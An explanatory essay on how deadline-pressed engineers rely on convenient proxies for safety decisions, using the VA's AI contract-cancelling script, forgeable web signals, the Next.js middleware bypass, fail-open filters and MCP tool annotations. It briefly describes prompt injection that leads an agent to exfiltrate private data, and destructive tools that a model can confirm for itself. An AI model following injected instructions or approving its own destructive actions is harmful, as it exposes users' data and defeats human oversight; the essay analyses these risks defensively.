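# How engineers under deadline substitute convenient proxies for hard safety judgments

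## What it means to substitute a proxy for a safety judgment

People who build AI systems often have to decide whether it is safe to run an AI agent's command, serve a user who may be a minor, use a component from an outside supplier, or release a new model. A sound judgment takes time and usually requires someone who knows the subject well. Information that is easier to get is nearly always available, such as the label a tool's maker wrote for it or the model's own confidence score, and a team with a deadline may rely on that instead. A proxy is information used in place of a judgment. Engineering is full of proxies, and most do no harm. Faulty ones are hard to spot in advance, partly because they look just like sound ones.

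A US government contract review from 2025 makes a useful first case, because the engineer published his code and reporters obtained its output.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it pays outside companies for much of what they need to operate. On 26 February 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14222* (2025), on federal spending. It required the head of each agency to review all existing contracts and grants the order covered, and to end or change them where appropriate, within 30 days, by 28 March. The VA counted about 76,000 contracts.

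Sahil Lavingia joined the department on 17 March, eleven days before the deadline. He was a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience, but no background in health care or government and no formal training in AI. He came through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. His published diary, *DOGE Days*, describes the existing method, in which staff located a contract, contacted the people responsible for it and worked out whether the service was necessary. He thought this manual and tedious, and proposed a script. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, examined the tool in June 2025 and reported that he finished the first version on his second day, with an AI system helping to write the code. He told its reporters that nobody could do the job by hand in 30 days. Both the order and Lavingia's account document the deadline.

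The script went through the contracts one at a time, sending only the first 10,000 characters of each, roughly 2,500 words, to an OpenAI language model in two passes. The first pass extracted facts such as the vendor's name and the total value. The second classified the contract as "munchable" or not, using Lavingia's word for a contract that the VA could cancel. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica pointed out that other OpenAI models accepted inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

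The model's criteria mostly ranked contracts by how far the work was from direct patient care. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the prompt with ProPublica's commentary. The prompt put direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, at level 0 and necessary consultants whose work the VA could not bring in-house at level 1. Contracts at both levels were to be kept. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as was anything VA employees could easily do themselves. The prompt did not explain how the VA operates or which contracts federal law required. Nearly every justification the model returned contained some version of the phrase "direct patient care".

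The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked internet service for VA offices as "munchable" on the grounds that connectivity was several layers away from clinical care. It also marked many audit and compliance contracts, although the prompt listed these as exceptions.

The most telling error involved a contract for preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts, the hoists that hospital staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves. The model returned "not found" for every field, but still classed the contract as munchable because it assumed the contract covered administrative support. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. The prompt included a line protecting the maintenance of critical medical equipment, but it also listed "healthcare technology management",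 the industry's term for maintaining such equipment, among the services to cut.

ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled. One was to maintain a gene sequencing device that researchers used to develop cancer treatments, and another was to analyze blood samples for a VA research project.

### Did the list decide anything?

Lavingia and the department both replied that people made the decisions. Lavingia said he listed the munchable contracts first and the others below, then gave the list to VA employees, who also corrected the wrong dollar values. He said that no contract ended "without human review" and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that the decisions rested on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews", and that the reviewers included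 career specialists responsible for the contracts.

If that is right, the tool only sorted a queue, and its mistakes wasted some reading time. The numbers give this account some support, since two dozen known cancellations out of more than 2,000 flags is far from automatic execution, though the true count may be higher. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, later looked at 2,210 contract actions and found that the VA had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) adds that, according to the watchdog, staff had worked fast and under strict deadlines but had generally met the requirements for terminating contracts. But those requirements come from procurement law, and an official can meet all of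 them and still end a service that a ward depends on.

The evidence on the other side is mostly about speed. VA employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) cites the inspector general's report for the fact that on 21 February officials received 1,049 contract actions to review, clear with senior managers and report on in less than 11 hours. The post is a weak source, since it comes from a small blog and has a satirical tone. One person would have had under 38 seconds for each action, though several offices shared the work and so had longer. Some offices still did not finish, and by the blog's account VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to proceed anyway.

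All of this happened before Lavingia arrived, and the 11-hour review even predated the executive order. That review shows what "human review" could amount to at the VA that winter, but not what became of Lavingia's list. The tool also can't be blamed for the department's totals, because the VA announced those cancellations on 5 March, twelve days before he started, in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025). Nobody has publicly matched the inspector general's 2,210 actions to the contracts that the tool flagged.

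A less obvious weakness in the department's reply is that its human reviewers used criteria similar to the tool's. In *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025), Kasperowicz explained that career employees also judged contracts by "how closely they support veterans". He added that the VA would keep services it could not provide itself. That test is broader than the tool's first one, but the tool also contained a version of it. A second check catches the first one's errors only where it draws on different knowledge or criteria. A nurse who uses a ceiling lift every day would have seen the mistake at once, but a manager with a few hours to judge a long list of contracts by their closeness to veterans might well have repeated it.

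The record supports criticism of the first pass, in which closeness to patient care served as a proxy for need and the script replaced asking the responsible staff. Whether the same thing happened at the final decision remains unproven.

### The terms

A *safety gate* is a point in a system or release process where something is allowed, blocked or sent for review on safety grounds. In the VA case, the gate was the point between proposing to cancel a contract and cancelling it. Deciding to stop maintaining patient hoists is a safety decision, even though the officials involved thought of it as a spending review.

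The *target judgment* is the question the gate is meant to answer, which here was something like "will patients or staff come to harm if this service stops?" A *proxy signal* is readily available information used in place of that judgment. The VA tool layered three proxies. It used closeness to patient care in place of need, the model's verdict in place of closeness, and the first few pages in place of the whole contract. Each could be wrong independently of the others, and a longer input or a better model would have fixed only the last two. In GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica journalists, noted that the scale behind the first proxy had a built-in assumption that anyone unlike a bedside nurse was not directly involved in care.

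An *authoritative signal* comes from a source that is in a position to know the answer and that the party being checked cannot set or alter. At the VA, the party being checked was whoever wanted to cancel a contract. Authoritative signals for the dollar values were easy to find, since public databases such as USASpending held the correct figures. Waldo Jaquith, who had overseen technology contracting at the US Treasury, said the tool's makers were "looking for information where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". On whether a service was needed, the nearest thing to an authoritative signal was the official who ran it. That official may have an interest in keeping the service, so the answer deserves some scrutiny, but the official knows what the service does.

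The VA later made a similar error with contract values, though there is no sign that Lavingia's tool was involved. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) compares the $1.1 billion with the $120.9 billion that the department had first reported. Bureaucracy Times attributes part of the inflation to a tracking dashboard that miscalculated contract values, including a $74 million contract that was reported to Congress as worth more than $21 billion.

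*Substitution* means using a proxy signal to decide the gate as if it were the target judgment, without checking how closely the two agree. Psychologists describe a related habit of answering an easier question than the one asked, but this definition does not depend on anyone's state of mind. A team can substitute knowingly, or by copying a setting from its last project.

A gate's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it stops. In the VA example, the cases are contract cancellations. The ceiling-lift contract was a miss because canceling it would have been harmful and the tool let the cancellation through. Sparing a useless consulting contract would have been a false alarm. ProPublica's findings show that misses occurred, but they don't give a miss rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many of the contracts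 the script processed were necessary, and nobody has published that count.

### Four questions to ask of a proxy

The case suggests four questions that apply equally to a list of forbidden commands or a supplier's certificate:

1. Who can set the signal?
2. How well does it track the target judgment on the cases that matter?
3. What happens when it is missing?
4. Who bears the cost of an error?

Software security has long dealt with the question of who can set a signal, because attackers forge whatever a gate trusts. At the VA, the people who wanted cancellations didn't need to forge anything, because they could edit the prompt that was supposed to check them. One part of the prompt listed clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and ProPublica found that every one of them dealt with cases in which the tool had flagged too little. Lavingia guessed that a DOGE colleague had found an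 earlier run not aggressive enough.

Overall accuracy is a misleading proxy for safety when harmful cases are rare. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 proposed cancellations would hurt somebody. A gate that approves all 1,000 is right 95% of the time, but its miss rate is 100%. A second gate stops 40 of the 50 harmful cancellations and wrongly stops 95 of the 950 harmless ones, which gives it a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It is right 89.5% of the time, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would favor the first gate.

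A proxy therefore needs to agree with the safety judgment on the harmful cases, and distance from the bedside was weakest on those. It gives the right answer for a nurse's contract, which hardly anybody would propose to cancel. But the VA needed a judgment on contracts for network connections, equipment maintenance and record audits. Distance from the bedside fails for these because they are several steps from any patient, yet the nurse cannot work without them.

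The ceiling-lift contract also shows the answer to the third question. With every field empty, the tool could not make the check it needed, but it proceeded anyway, which engineers call failing open. It could have failed closed by setting the contract aside for a person to read. The tool's printed justification treated the absence of evidence of clinical support as grounds for cancellation, so a badly scanned document or a long preamble could count against a service.

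If the tool missed a safety risk, the harm would have fallen on patients and on the staff who lift them. A false alarm would have meant a lost saving, noticed by the people assigned to find savings. The tool's makers could see a false alarm within the hour, while a miss might take months to surface in a hospital they had never visited. That difference alone would explain why all the corrections went in the same direction. The department denies that the terminations harmed veterans' care.

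### Tested rules, worn-out measures and accepted risks

Much of what looks like substitution is ordinary good practice. A tested rule of thumb is also a proxy, often a crude one, but someone has compared it with the target judgment on a fair sample of cases and knows roughly how often it fails. This testing, rather than the proxy's sophistication, separates good practice from substitution. Lavingia's criteria were much more elaborate than many rules that work well, but ProPublica's account describes no test of them against the target judgment.

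A test of 300 contracts, well under half a percent of the department's total, would have been enough. Suppose staff had drawn them at random from contracts they knew to be necessary, and the tool had flagged none. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) to the power of 300, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%. (This threshold is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) The result would have supported the claim that the tool missed no more than about one needed service in a hundred. A handful of flags would have shown within days that the tool was unfit to decide anything. The prompt's history suggests that its makers looked at results, but they counted only one kind of error. Revising a rule only when it flags too little lowers the false-alarm rate but allows the miss rate to rise.

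Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes a different failure, in which a measure that worked well stops working once people have a reason to aim at it. When teachers drill for the exam, for example, the marks cease to reflect what the pupils know. Substitution can go wrong even when the measure was never sound and nobody adapts to it. The people who drafted the ceiling-lift contract had no idea that a language model would read its opening pages, and the proxy still failed on it the first time.

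One can still follow the other. Lavingia posted his code publicly in late March, and contractors then wrote to him to try to make sure their contracts survived or to learn why they had not. An obvious next step would have been to put the words "direct patient care" in the first paragraph of every contract, though there is no evidence that anyone did. That would have made a poor proxy worthless, and re-running an old test would not have revealed the problem, because the test would have used contracts from before the change.

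Accepted risk is the hardest of these to tell apart from outside, because the gate may behave the same way. A manager may know that a check is weak, decide that waiting for a better one would do more harm, and keep it. For that to be a legitimate decision, somebody with the authority to make it has to state the gap, say what could go wrong, and sign their name, preferably with a date for review. At the VA this would have meant a memo saying that the tool read only the first 2,500 words, that some needed services would appear on the list, and that a named official accepted the consequences. Instead, employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision to end a particular contract. Lavingia was frank with reporters about the tool's flaws, but only after he had left, too late to help anyone reading the list.

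### When a proxy is a fault

Every gate relies on a proxy because safety can't be observed directly, so using one is not in itself a mistake. Even the official who runs the ceiling-lift programme is predicting what will happen if maintenance stops. Using a proxy is a mistake when two conditions both hold. The first is that no later check with better information can overturn its result. The second is that nobody has either measured how well the proxy agrees with the safety judgment it replaces on the harmful cases, or knowingly accepted, on the record, that this agreement is unknown.

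Relying on a proxy without reason to expect it to be accurate is a mistake even if it turns out to be right every time, since the next batch of cases may differ. And a very inaccurate proxy can be harmless if it only sets the order in which people review items, provided they then review each one properly. This is why so much of the argument about the VA tool is about the quality of the review that followed. A sorted list helps reviewers who have weeks to spare, but if they have only a few hours, it becomes the decision for every item they do not reach, and probably for many that they do.

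By this standard, the contract values are the clearest error in the case. The correct figures were public, and looking them up would have been quicker than asking a language model to find them in the text, so the deadline doesn't excuse the error. The judgment of need is a harder case. With tens of thousands of contracts and eleven days, a rough first pass was probably the only way to get through them, and Lavingia doubted that even code made the task feasible. If he was right, the review should have been left unfinished on day 30. The order left room for that, because section 4(d) allowed an agency head, after consulting the DOGE team lead and the White House budget director, to exempt any contract in writing from all or part of the order.

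## What software security learned about signals that can be forged

Security engineers have spent half a century on the first of the four questions, who can set the signal.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for software that guards stored information. Testers had by then broken into many general-purpose systems, and nobody knew a method for building one without flaws. Part of the difficulty was that to prove a system prevents all unauthorized use, a designer has to show that he has anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings about where designs tend to go wrong, and two of them apply directly to proxies.

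### Two principles from 1975

The principle of *fail-safe defaults* is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Everyone starts with no access, and the system lists the conditions for granting it. Suppose a company keeps its salary files on a shared server, with a list of the clerks who may open them. If the administrator forgets to add a new clerk, the clerk complains within the hour. Now suppose the list names the people who may *not* open the files, and the administrator forgets to add a new contractor. The contractor can read everyone's salary, and nobody calls to report it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this as their reason for the rule: a mistake in granting permission shows up quickly as a refusal, while a mistake in excluding people may go unnoticed in normal use. (Lists of forbidden commands for AI agents have the same weakness.)

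*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the rule with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. The safe default also depends on what the gate protects, since an exit that locked in both directions during a power cut would protect the stock but trap the staff.

*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also means being suspicious of any shortcut that saves the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. If a hospital dismisses a records clerk at noon, a system that saved the result of a nine o'clock check will still open patient files for her at two. Engineers save these results because checking every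 request takes time, while looking up a note marked "already checked" takes almost none. The system can trust that note only as far as it controls who can write it.

### The evil bit

An April Fools' joke provides a clear example of a security signal that attackers control. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) appeared on 1 April 2003 in the internet's official series of technical memos. The internet carries data in small units called packets, and the memo observes that firewalls have trouble telling malicious packets from merely unusual ones. It proposes using a spare bit in each packet's header. Attackers must set this "evil" bit to 1, and everyone else leaves it at 0. Firewalls must drop every incoming packet marked 1 and must not drop any packet marked 0.

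Any firewall could easily read the bit, and if attackers complied, the scheme would have no misses and no false alarms. A trial on a company's ordinary traffic would also make it look excellent, because honest senders would never set the bit. The only flaw is that the scheme relies on attackers to set the bit. Bellovin raises this in the memo's last section, where he treats an attacker's refusal as a malfunction, warning that firewalls cannot do their job properly if "faulty components" fail to set the bit when appropriate.

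A firewall could sensibly use the bit to drop packets marked 1, because a sender gains nothing by falsely declaring his own traffic an attack. The harm comes from the other half of the rule, which requires the firewall to treat a packet as harmless if its sender says it is. A gate can often use a self-set signal by acting on admissions of danger and ignoring assurances of safety.

### Hidden prices and homemade cookies

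Online shops had already made the same mistake in earnest. Their order forms held the item's price in a hidden field, which the browser doesn't display. When the buyer placed the order, the browser sent the price back, and the shop charged it. A buyer could save the page, edit the price and submit the form. ISS X-Force's *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications* (2000), an alert from a security company's research team, identified eleven shopping-cart programs that accepted the edited price.

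Several of these programs also checked the referrer, a line in which the browser reports the page that a request came from, to confirm that the form had come from the shop. Like the first check, this one relied on information the buyer could alter. Often the buyer didn't need to alter it, because Internet Explorer 5 left out the referrer when someone submitted a form from a page saved on their own disk, and the programs accepted orders without one.

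The shops set their own prices, so they didn't need to get them from the buyer, just as the VA didn't need to get its contract values from a language model. Forty-five days after being notified, eight of the eleven suppliers had changed their software and three had offered no fix. The alert does not explain why so many programmers chose the same design, so we can only presume they were under deadline.

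MITRE's *CWE-807*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this mistake "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision". It covers any protection mechanism that relies on an input an untrusted party can change to bypass the protection. Developers usually make this mistake because they believe nobody can modify hidden fields or cookies. (A cookie is text that a website stores in the visitor's browser, which returns it with each later request.) Testing with an ordinary browser doesn't reveal the problem, because the browser returns cookies exactly as it received them. But a visitor can edit the cookie or use a different program.

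In one of MITRE's examples, a medical records site stores a cookie named "authenticated" with the value 1 after a successful login, so that the visitor doesn't have to type the password again. On later requests, the code displays the patient's history if it finds the cookie. Someone who has never logged in can create that cookie by hand and skip the password check. MITRE notes that the programmer "even diligently" made the cookie expire after two hours. The site's design is a severe breach of the rule of complete mediation, because it leaves the saved result of the check with the person being checked. MITRE also lists real products with the same fault, including a dating application that gave administrator rights to any visitor whose "admin" cookie was set to 1.

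The best repair is to keep such records on the server. If some data must stay with the visitor, the server can attach a message authentication code, a short string that it computes from the data and a secret key. A visitor who edits the data can't compute the matching string without the key, so the server detects the change. The shopping-cart alert recommended an early version of this technique, which Lincoln Stein had described in a magazine in 1998. Although the remedy is old and takes little effort, the weakness persists. MITRE added it to the catalogue in 2010 and still rates the likelihood of exploitation as high. The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of web application security risks, includes it under "Insecure Design".

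### The Next.js header

Next.js is a framework for building web applications, maintained by the company Vercel. Socket, a software security firm, put Next.js downloads at more than nine million a week. Developers can write *middleware*, code that runs on each incoming request before the application produces a page, and many use it to check whether the visitor has logged in.

Middleware sometimes has to fetch another page from the same application. That fetch would trigger the middleware again, which could create an endless loop. To prevent this, Next.js attached an internal header, a labelled line of information, to the request. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that the header indicated the middleware had already run, so the routing code skipped the middleware.

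This was a reasonable way to stop loops. But in an application that checks logins in middleware, skipping the middleware also skips the login check, and the routing code accepted the header from anyone. An outsider who added it to a request could reach pages reserved for logged-in users or administrators. A header meant to prevent loops was now treated as a sign that a request had already been checked, apparently without anyone choosing it as a security control. Developers gave it that role by putting their login checks in middleware, though most of them had probably never heard of the header, since Vercel had not documented it.

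In its defense, Vercel says it does not recommend middleware as the only protection for a page. According to the project's own notice, Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), applications that checked the login again later were safe. Applications hosted on Vercel were also safe because their routing ran in a separate system, though Vercel calls this protection incidental.

The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-29927. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-29927 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, GitHub scored its severity at 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. GitHub classified it as improper authorization rather than CWE-807, although it fits the definition of CWE-807 well. The damage seems to have been modest. A week after the disclosure, Datadog Security Labs' *Understanding CVE-2025-29927* (2025) reported relatively few scans for the flaw, most of them poorly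 aimed.

Vercel also relied on a proxy when it handled the report, giving it a lower priority because the versions it named were old. Two researchers, Rachid Allam and Yassir Alam, had reported the flaw on 27 February 2025 and named only version 12 of Next.js, when version 15 was current. A second message on 1 March extended the report to recent versions, but several overlapping reports and internal discussions caused further delay. On 5 March the security team replied with a plan to end security support for versions 11 and 12. On 14 March the report reached the Next.js engineers, who pushed a first patch about two hours after starting work. Fixed releases for versions 14 and 15 followed on 17 and 18 March, and the public advisory on 21 March.

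The report waited 15 days for a job whose first draft took an afternoon. Vercel had judged it by the age of the version it named instead of the severity of the flaw. Anyone can read a version number off a report, but it takes an engineer who knows the code to find out whether the current version has the same fault. The researchers reported what they knew at the time and misled nobody. Vercel's account mentions a queue but no deadline for either the triage or the original design of the header, so time pressure is again only a presumption.

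### What forging does to a miss rate

An invented example shows how much a forgeable signal can raise a gate's miss rate. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests and its gate stops 90% of them, so 10 pass and the miss rate is 10%. If 60 of the 100 come from people who forge the signal the gate relies on, all 60 pass. The gate still stops 90% of the other 40, so 4 more pass and the miss rate rises to 64%.

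Overall accuracy again barely reflects the harm. If the gate never stops a harmless request, its accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%, while the number of harmful requests it lets through rises more than sixfold.

If *f* is the share of harmful requests whose senders set the signal in their own favor, and *m* is the miss rate on the rest, then the total miss rate is *f* + (1 − *f*)*m*. With *f* at 60%, improving the gate's detection from 90% to 99% reduces misses only from 64 to about 60 per 100 harmful requests. Preventing senders from setting the signal reduces them to 10, even with detection still at 90%. A team that responds to misses by training a better classifier may be reducing *m* when most of the misses come from *f*.

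The team also can't learn *f* from last month's logs, because *f* depends on what attackers know. For the Next.js header, *f* was presumably close to zero while only a few people understood the flaw. After 21 March it could have risen to almost any value without any change in the software. Even a carefully measured average accuracy is therefore little help in judging a signal that the party being checked controls.

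### When no answer arrives

An attacker who can't forge a signal may still be able to block it. The gate then has to either refuse the request (fail closed) or let it through (fail open), as the VA's script did with its empty fields. Web browser developers spent more than a decade on this choice.

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If a thief may have copied the site's secret key, the authority revokes the certificate, and browsers should stop accepting it. For years browsers could check for revocation by asking the authority during each visit, but they accepted the certificate anyway when no answer came. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, gave the reasons in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Connections to the authorities sometimes failed at random. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocked them until the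 guest had logged in, and logging in itself required a certificate. And if browsers had rejected certificates whenever no answer came, anyone who knocked out one authority's servers could have made many websites unreachable.

These are good reasons, but the resulting check gave almost no protection. An attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to exploit a stolen key, and an attacker who can do that can usually also block the request to the authority, so *f* in the formula above is close to 1. Two years earlier, in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley had written that such a check is like "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", working 99% of the time but only when nobody needs it.

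In 2017 Kirk Hall, a participant in the forum where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules, revived the argument from averages. He asked browsers to turn the checks on again and let them fail open. Even if 10% of queries got no timely reply, he argued, correct warnings in the other 90% would make users much safer. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, replied for Mozilla by quoting the seat-belt line. Hall's argument would hold if the missing replies were spread at random across honest and hostile connections, but an attacker can make sure that his own connection gets no timely reply.

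Langley allowed for one exception. When a computer checks the signature on a program that arrived by email, a check that fails open is still worthwhile, because a person who can send an email usually can't block the recipient's connection to the authority. The check and its default are the same as in the browser, but here the attacker usually can't control the signal.

Browser makers eventually got around the dilemma by downloading revocation data in advance. Chrome began sending its users a short list of important revocations, which an attacker could defeat only by blocking every update from the moment of revocation onward. Recent versions of the list include only about 35,000 of the four million revoked certificates, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Firefox now keeps a compressed record of all the revocations in public certificate logs, refreshes it every 12 hours and checks certificates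 against it locally. This takes about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day and became practical only after Mozilla devised a new data structure.

AI services face the same choice. As of October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for the filter that screens harmful text in its Azure OpenAI service, stated that if the filter was down or could not finish in time, the request would "still complete without content filtering". The reply carried the ordinary success code and an error note that the customer's software had to look for. The deadline here is a time limit that a machine enforces on each request, not one that a manager set for a team. Failing open may be the right choice for a program that summarizes recipes. In a service for children, a customer who overlooked the error note would pass along unfiltered replies whenever the filter was overloaded, and if users could cause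 the overload, they could turn off the filtering themselves.

### Honest mistakes

Security engineers assume an opponent, but many AI failures don't involve one. The people who wrote the VA's ceiling-lift contract were not trying to trick the script. A model can also give a wrong answer with 95% confidence without any attempt to deceive. Message authentication codes and server-side records are little help here, because they show only where a signal came from and whether anyone has altered it since. The script would have given the same verdict on an authenticated copy of the contract.

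Measurement is more useful when nobody is trying to defeat the check. Publishing a gap doesn't make honest errors more likely to fall into it, so a miss rate from a fair sample should hold for the next batch of cases if the batch is similar. If there are no attackers, a gate that fails closed to stop them still blocks legitimate users, who may then press for its removal.

In many cases in between, the person who sets the signal means no harm but wants a particular answer, as when a supplier describes its own product. Asking who can set the signal is still useful in these cases, but a signal from a trustworthy source can be wrong. A developer may label a tool "read-only" in good faith, having forgotten that it also deletes temporary files. A digital signature on the label would verify who wrote it but would not reveal the error.

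## Labels that people and tools give themselves

The read-only label is a standard feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI applications to outside programs. MCP lets a tool's author state whether the tool is dangerous, much as online services let users state their age or occupation. In both cases, the label comes from the party that the gate is supposed to check.

### How an AI application calls a tool

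MCP divides work between two kinds of program. The *host* is the application a person uses, such as a coding assistant or a chat program, and runs the language model. A *server* is a separate program that offers *tools*, which are actions the model can request, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file.

When the host connects, it requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a description, the inputs it takes and any annotations. The host passes this list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The host then sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result, and the host passes the result to the model. In a sample request from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement of its July revision, the tool is called "search" and the input is "otters".

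The safety gate belongs between the model's choice and the server's action. The host can provide it by asking the user before sending the request, or the server can provide it by sending the host a question to show the user. The second method, called *elicitation* in MCP, works only if the host supports it.

Tool annotations are meant to help the host decide when to ask. The March 2025 revision of the protocol introduced four yes-or-no hints:

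| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a host can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | true | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | Treat the result as possibly hostile |

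The defaults follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, so a host should treat a tool without annotations as dangerous. Marking a tool as destructive therefore gives a host that follows this rule no new information. Only a reassuring label can change what the host does, and that is the kind of label a dishonest author would fake.

### What is an untrusted hint worth?

Reviewers of the original proposal saw this problem, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it were reliable, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". (The client is the part of the host that talks to a server.) Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, which is only a display name.

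The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides for itself which servers to trust. Hosmer's rule seems too strict for titles, since a false title can at worst confuse somebody, but right for the read-only hint, because a host has no reason to skip a confirmation based on an unknown server's label. A company that writes its own servers and keeps them behind a login can act on its own labels, and has to worry only about honest mistakes.

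Few hosts make this distinction. According to the March 2026 post, most clients treat a server as trusted because the user installed it. This replaces one proxy with another. Someone who installs a calendar server wants help with their calendar and may have looked at the publisher's name, but they have almost certainly not checked whether each tool's label is accurate.

A label can also be accurate without showing that a tool is safe. *Tool Annotations*, the software company Outreach's documentation for its MCP tools, describes a tool marked read-only as "safe to auto-approve". Outreach is presumably right that these tools don't alter anything, but reading can do harm too. The MCP post explains why with Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: it can read private data, it takes in text from strangers, and it can send information out.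 Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in an email or a calendar entry, so an attacker's text can direct the agent to read the private data and send it away. A tool that searches email is correctly labelled read-only, but its danger depends on which other tools the agent has.

Several proposals would add labels that help a host spot such combinations. In mid-2026 some were still drafts, and the Model Context Protocol group working on annotations still listed as an open question how annotations should relate to trust and human approval.

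### How many tools carry a useful label

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the annotations on servers that anyone can reach over the internet. They requested tool lists from 9,234 servers in a 27 July 2026 snapshot of MCP's official registry, without calling any of the tools. A little over half of the servers responded, listing 98,291 tools in total.

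Although 74% of the tools carried at least one hint, a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%.

Many of the hints also carried no information. Authors had set the destructive hint on 65.8% of tools, but it applies only to tools that change something, and most of those tools were also labeled read-only. Only 12.9% of tools had a meaningful destructive hint, whether set to yes or no, and authors had marked just 3.1% as destructive. These last two figures barely change when the dominant publisher is excluded.

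In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly drew 400 servers of the kind people install on their own computers, tried to start each once, and got 195 running. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 58.8% had no annotations. The same method gave 41.5% on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so a team that judged by well-known servers would overestimate how many tools have labels. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 26% of tools had no annotations, but their figure rises to 47.2% when the dominant publisher is excluded.

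In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had annotations on every tool, 122 had none, and no server had them on only some tools. Developers apparently decide once per server whether to annotate. Those who do seem to put some thought into it, or at least use a template that distinguishes between tools. Among the servers in Trofimov and Novikov's census that had several tools and used any hints, 76.7% used more than one combination of hints.

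Neither count compared the labels with what the tools do, so neither gives a miss rate.

### Who asks the user?

The MCP specification says that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't say which program must ensure this. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues read the source code of servers and hosts to find out whether either does. The paper opens with a database server whose tool can delete an entire database. The server is designed to ask the user to confirm, but if the host can't pass on the question, the server goes ahead without asking. Four of the hosts they examined, including the coding assistant Cline, neither pass on such questions by default nor ask any of their own. A user who connects the server to one of these hosts gets no chance to object to a deletion.

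For the server side, the study sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, the 200 most popular and 800 drawn at random from the rest. It counted a tool as destructive if the tool could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A script picked out tools that looked destructive, and two AI models from different companies classified 366 of them, with a third model settling disagreements. This left 269 destructive tools. Two people independently checked a sample of 60 tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. The people and the models disagreed more often about what counts as destructive, always because the models had included a tool the people thought harmless or reversible, such as one that renames a project.

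The script missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool, so they added the missed tools to their estimate. They concluded that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). About 70% have neither confirmation nor a label marking them as destructive, and another 20% have only the label.

Most of the remaining tools, 8.9% of the total, require a confirmation that the model can supply itself. Typically the tool has an input called "confirm" and runs only if its value is "true". The model fills in that input, so it can approve its own action. MITRE catalogues this weakness as CWE-807, with a website visitor supplying the input instead of a model. Well under 1% of destructive tools require a person's answer before they run.

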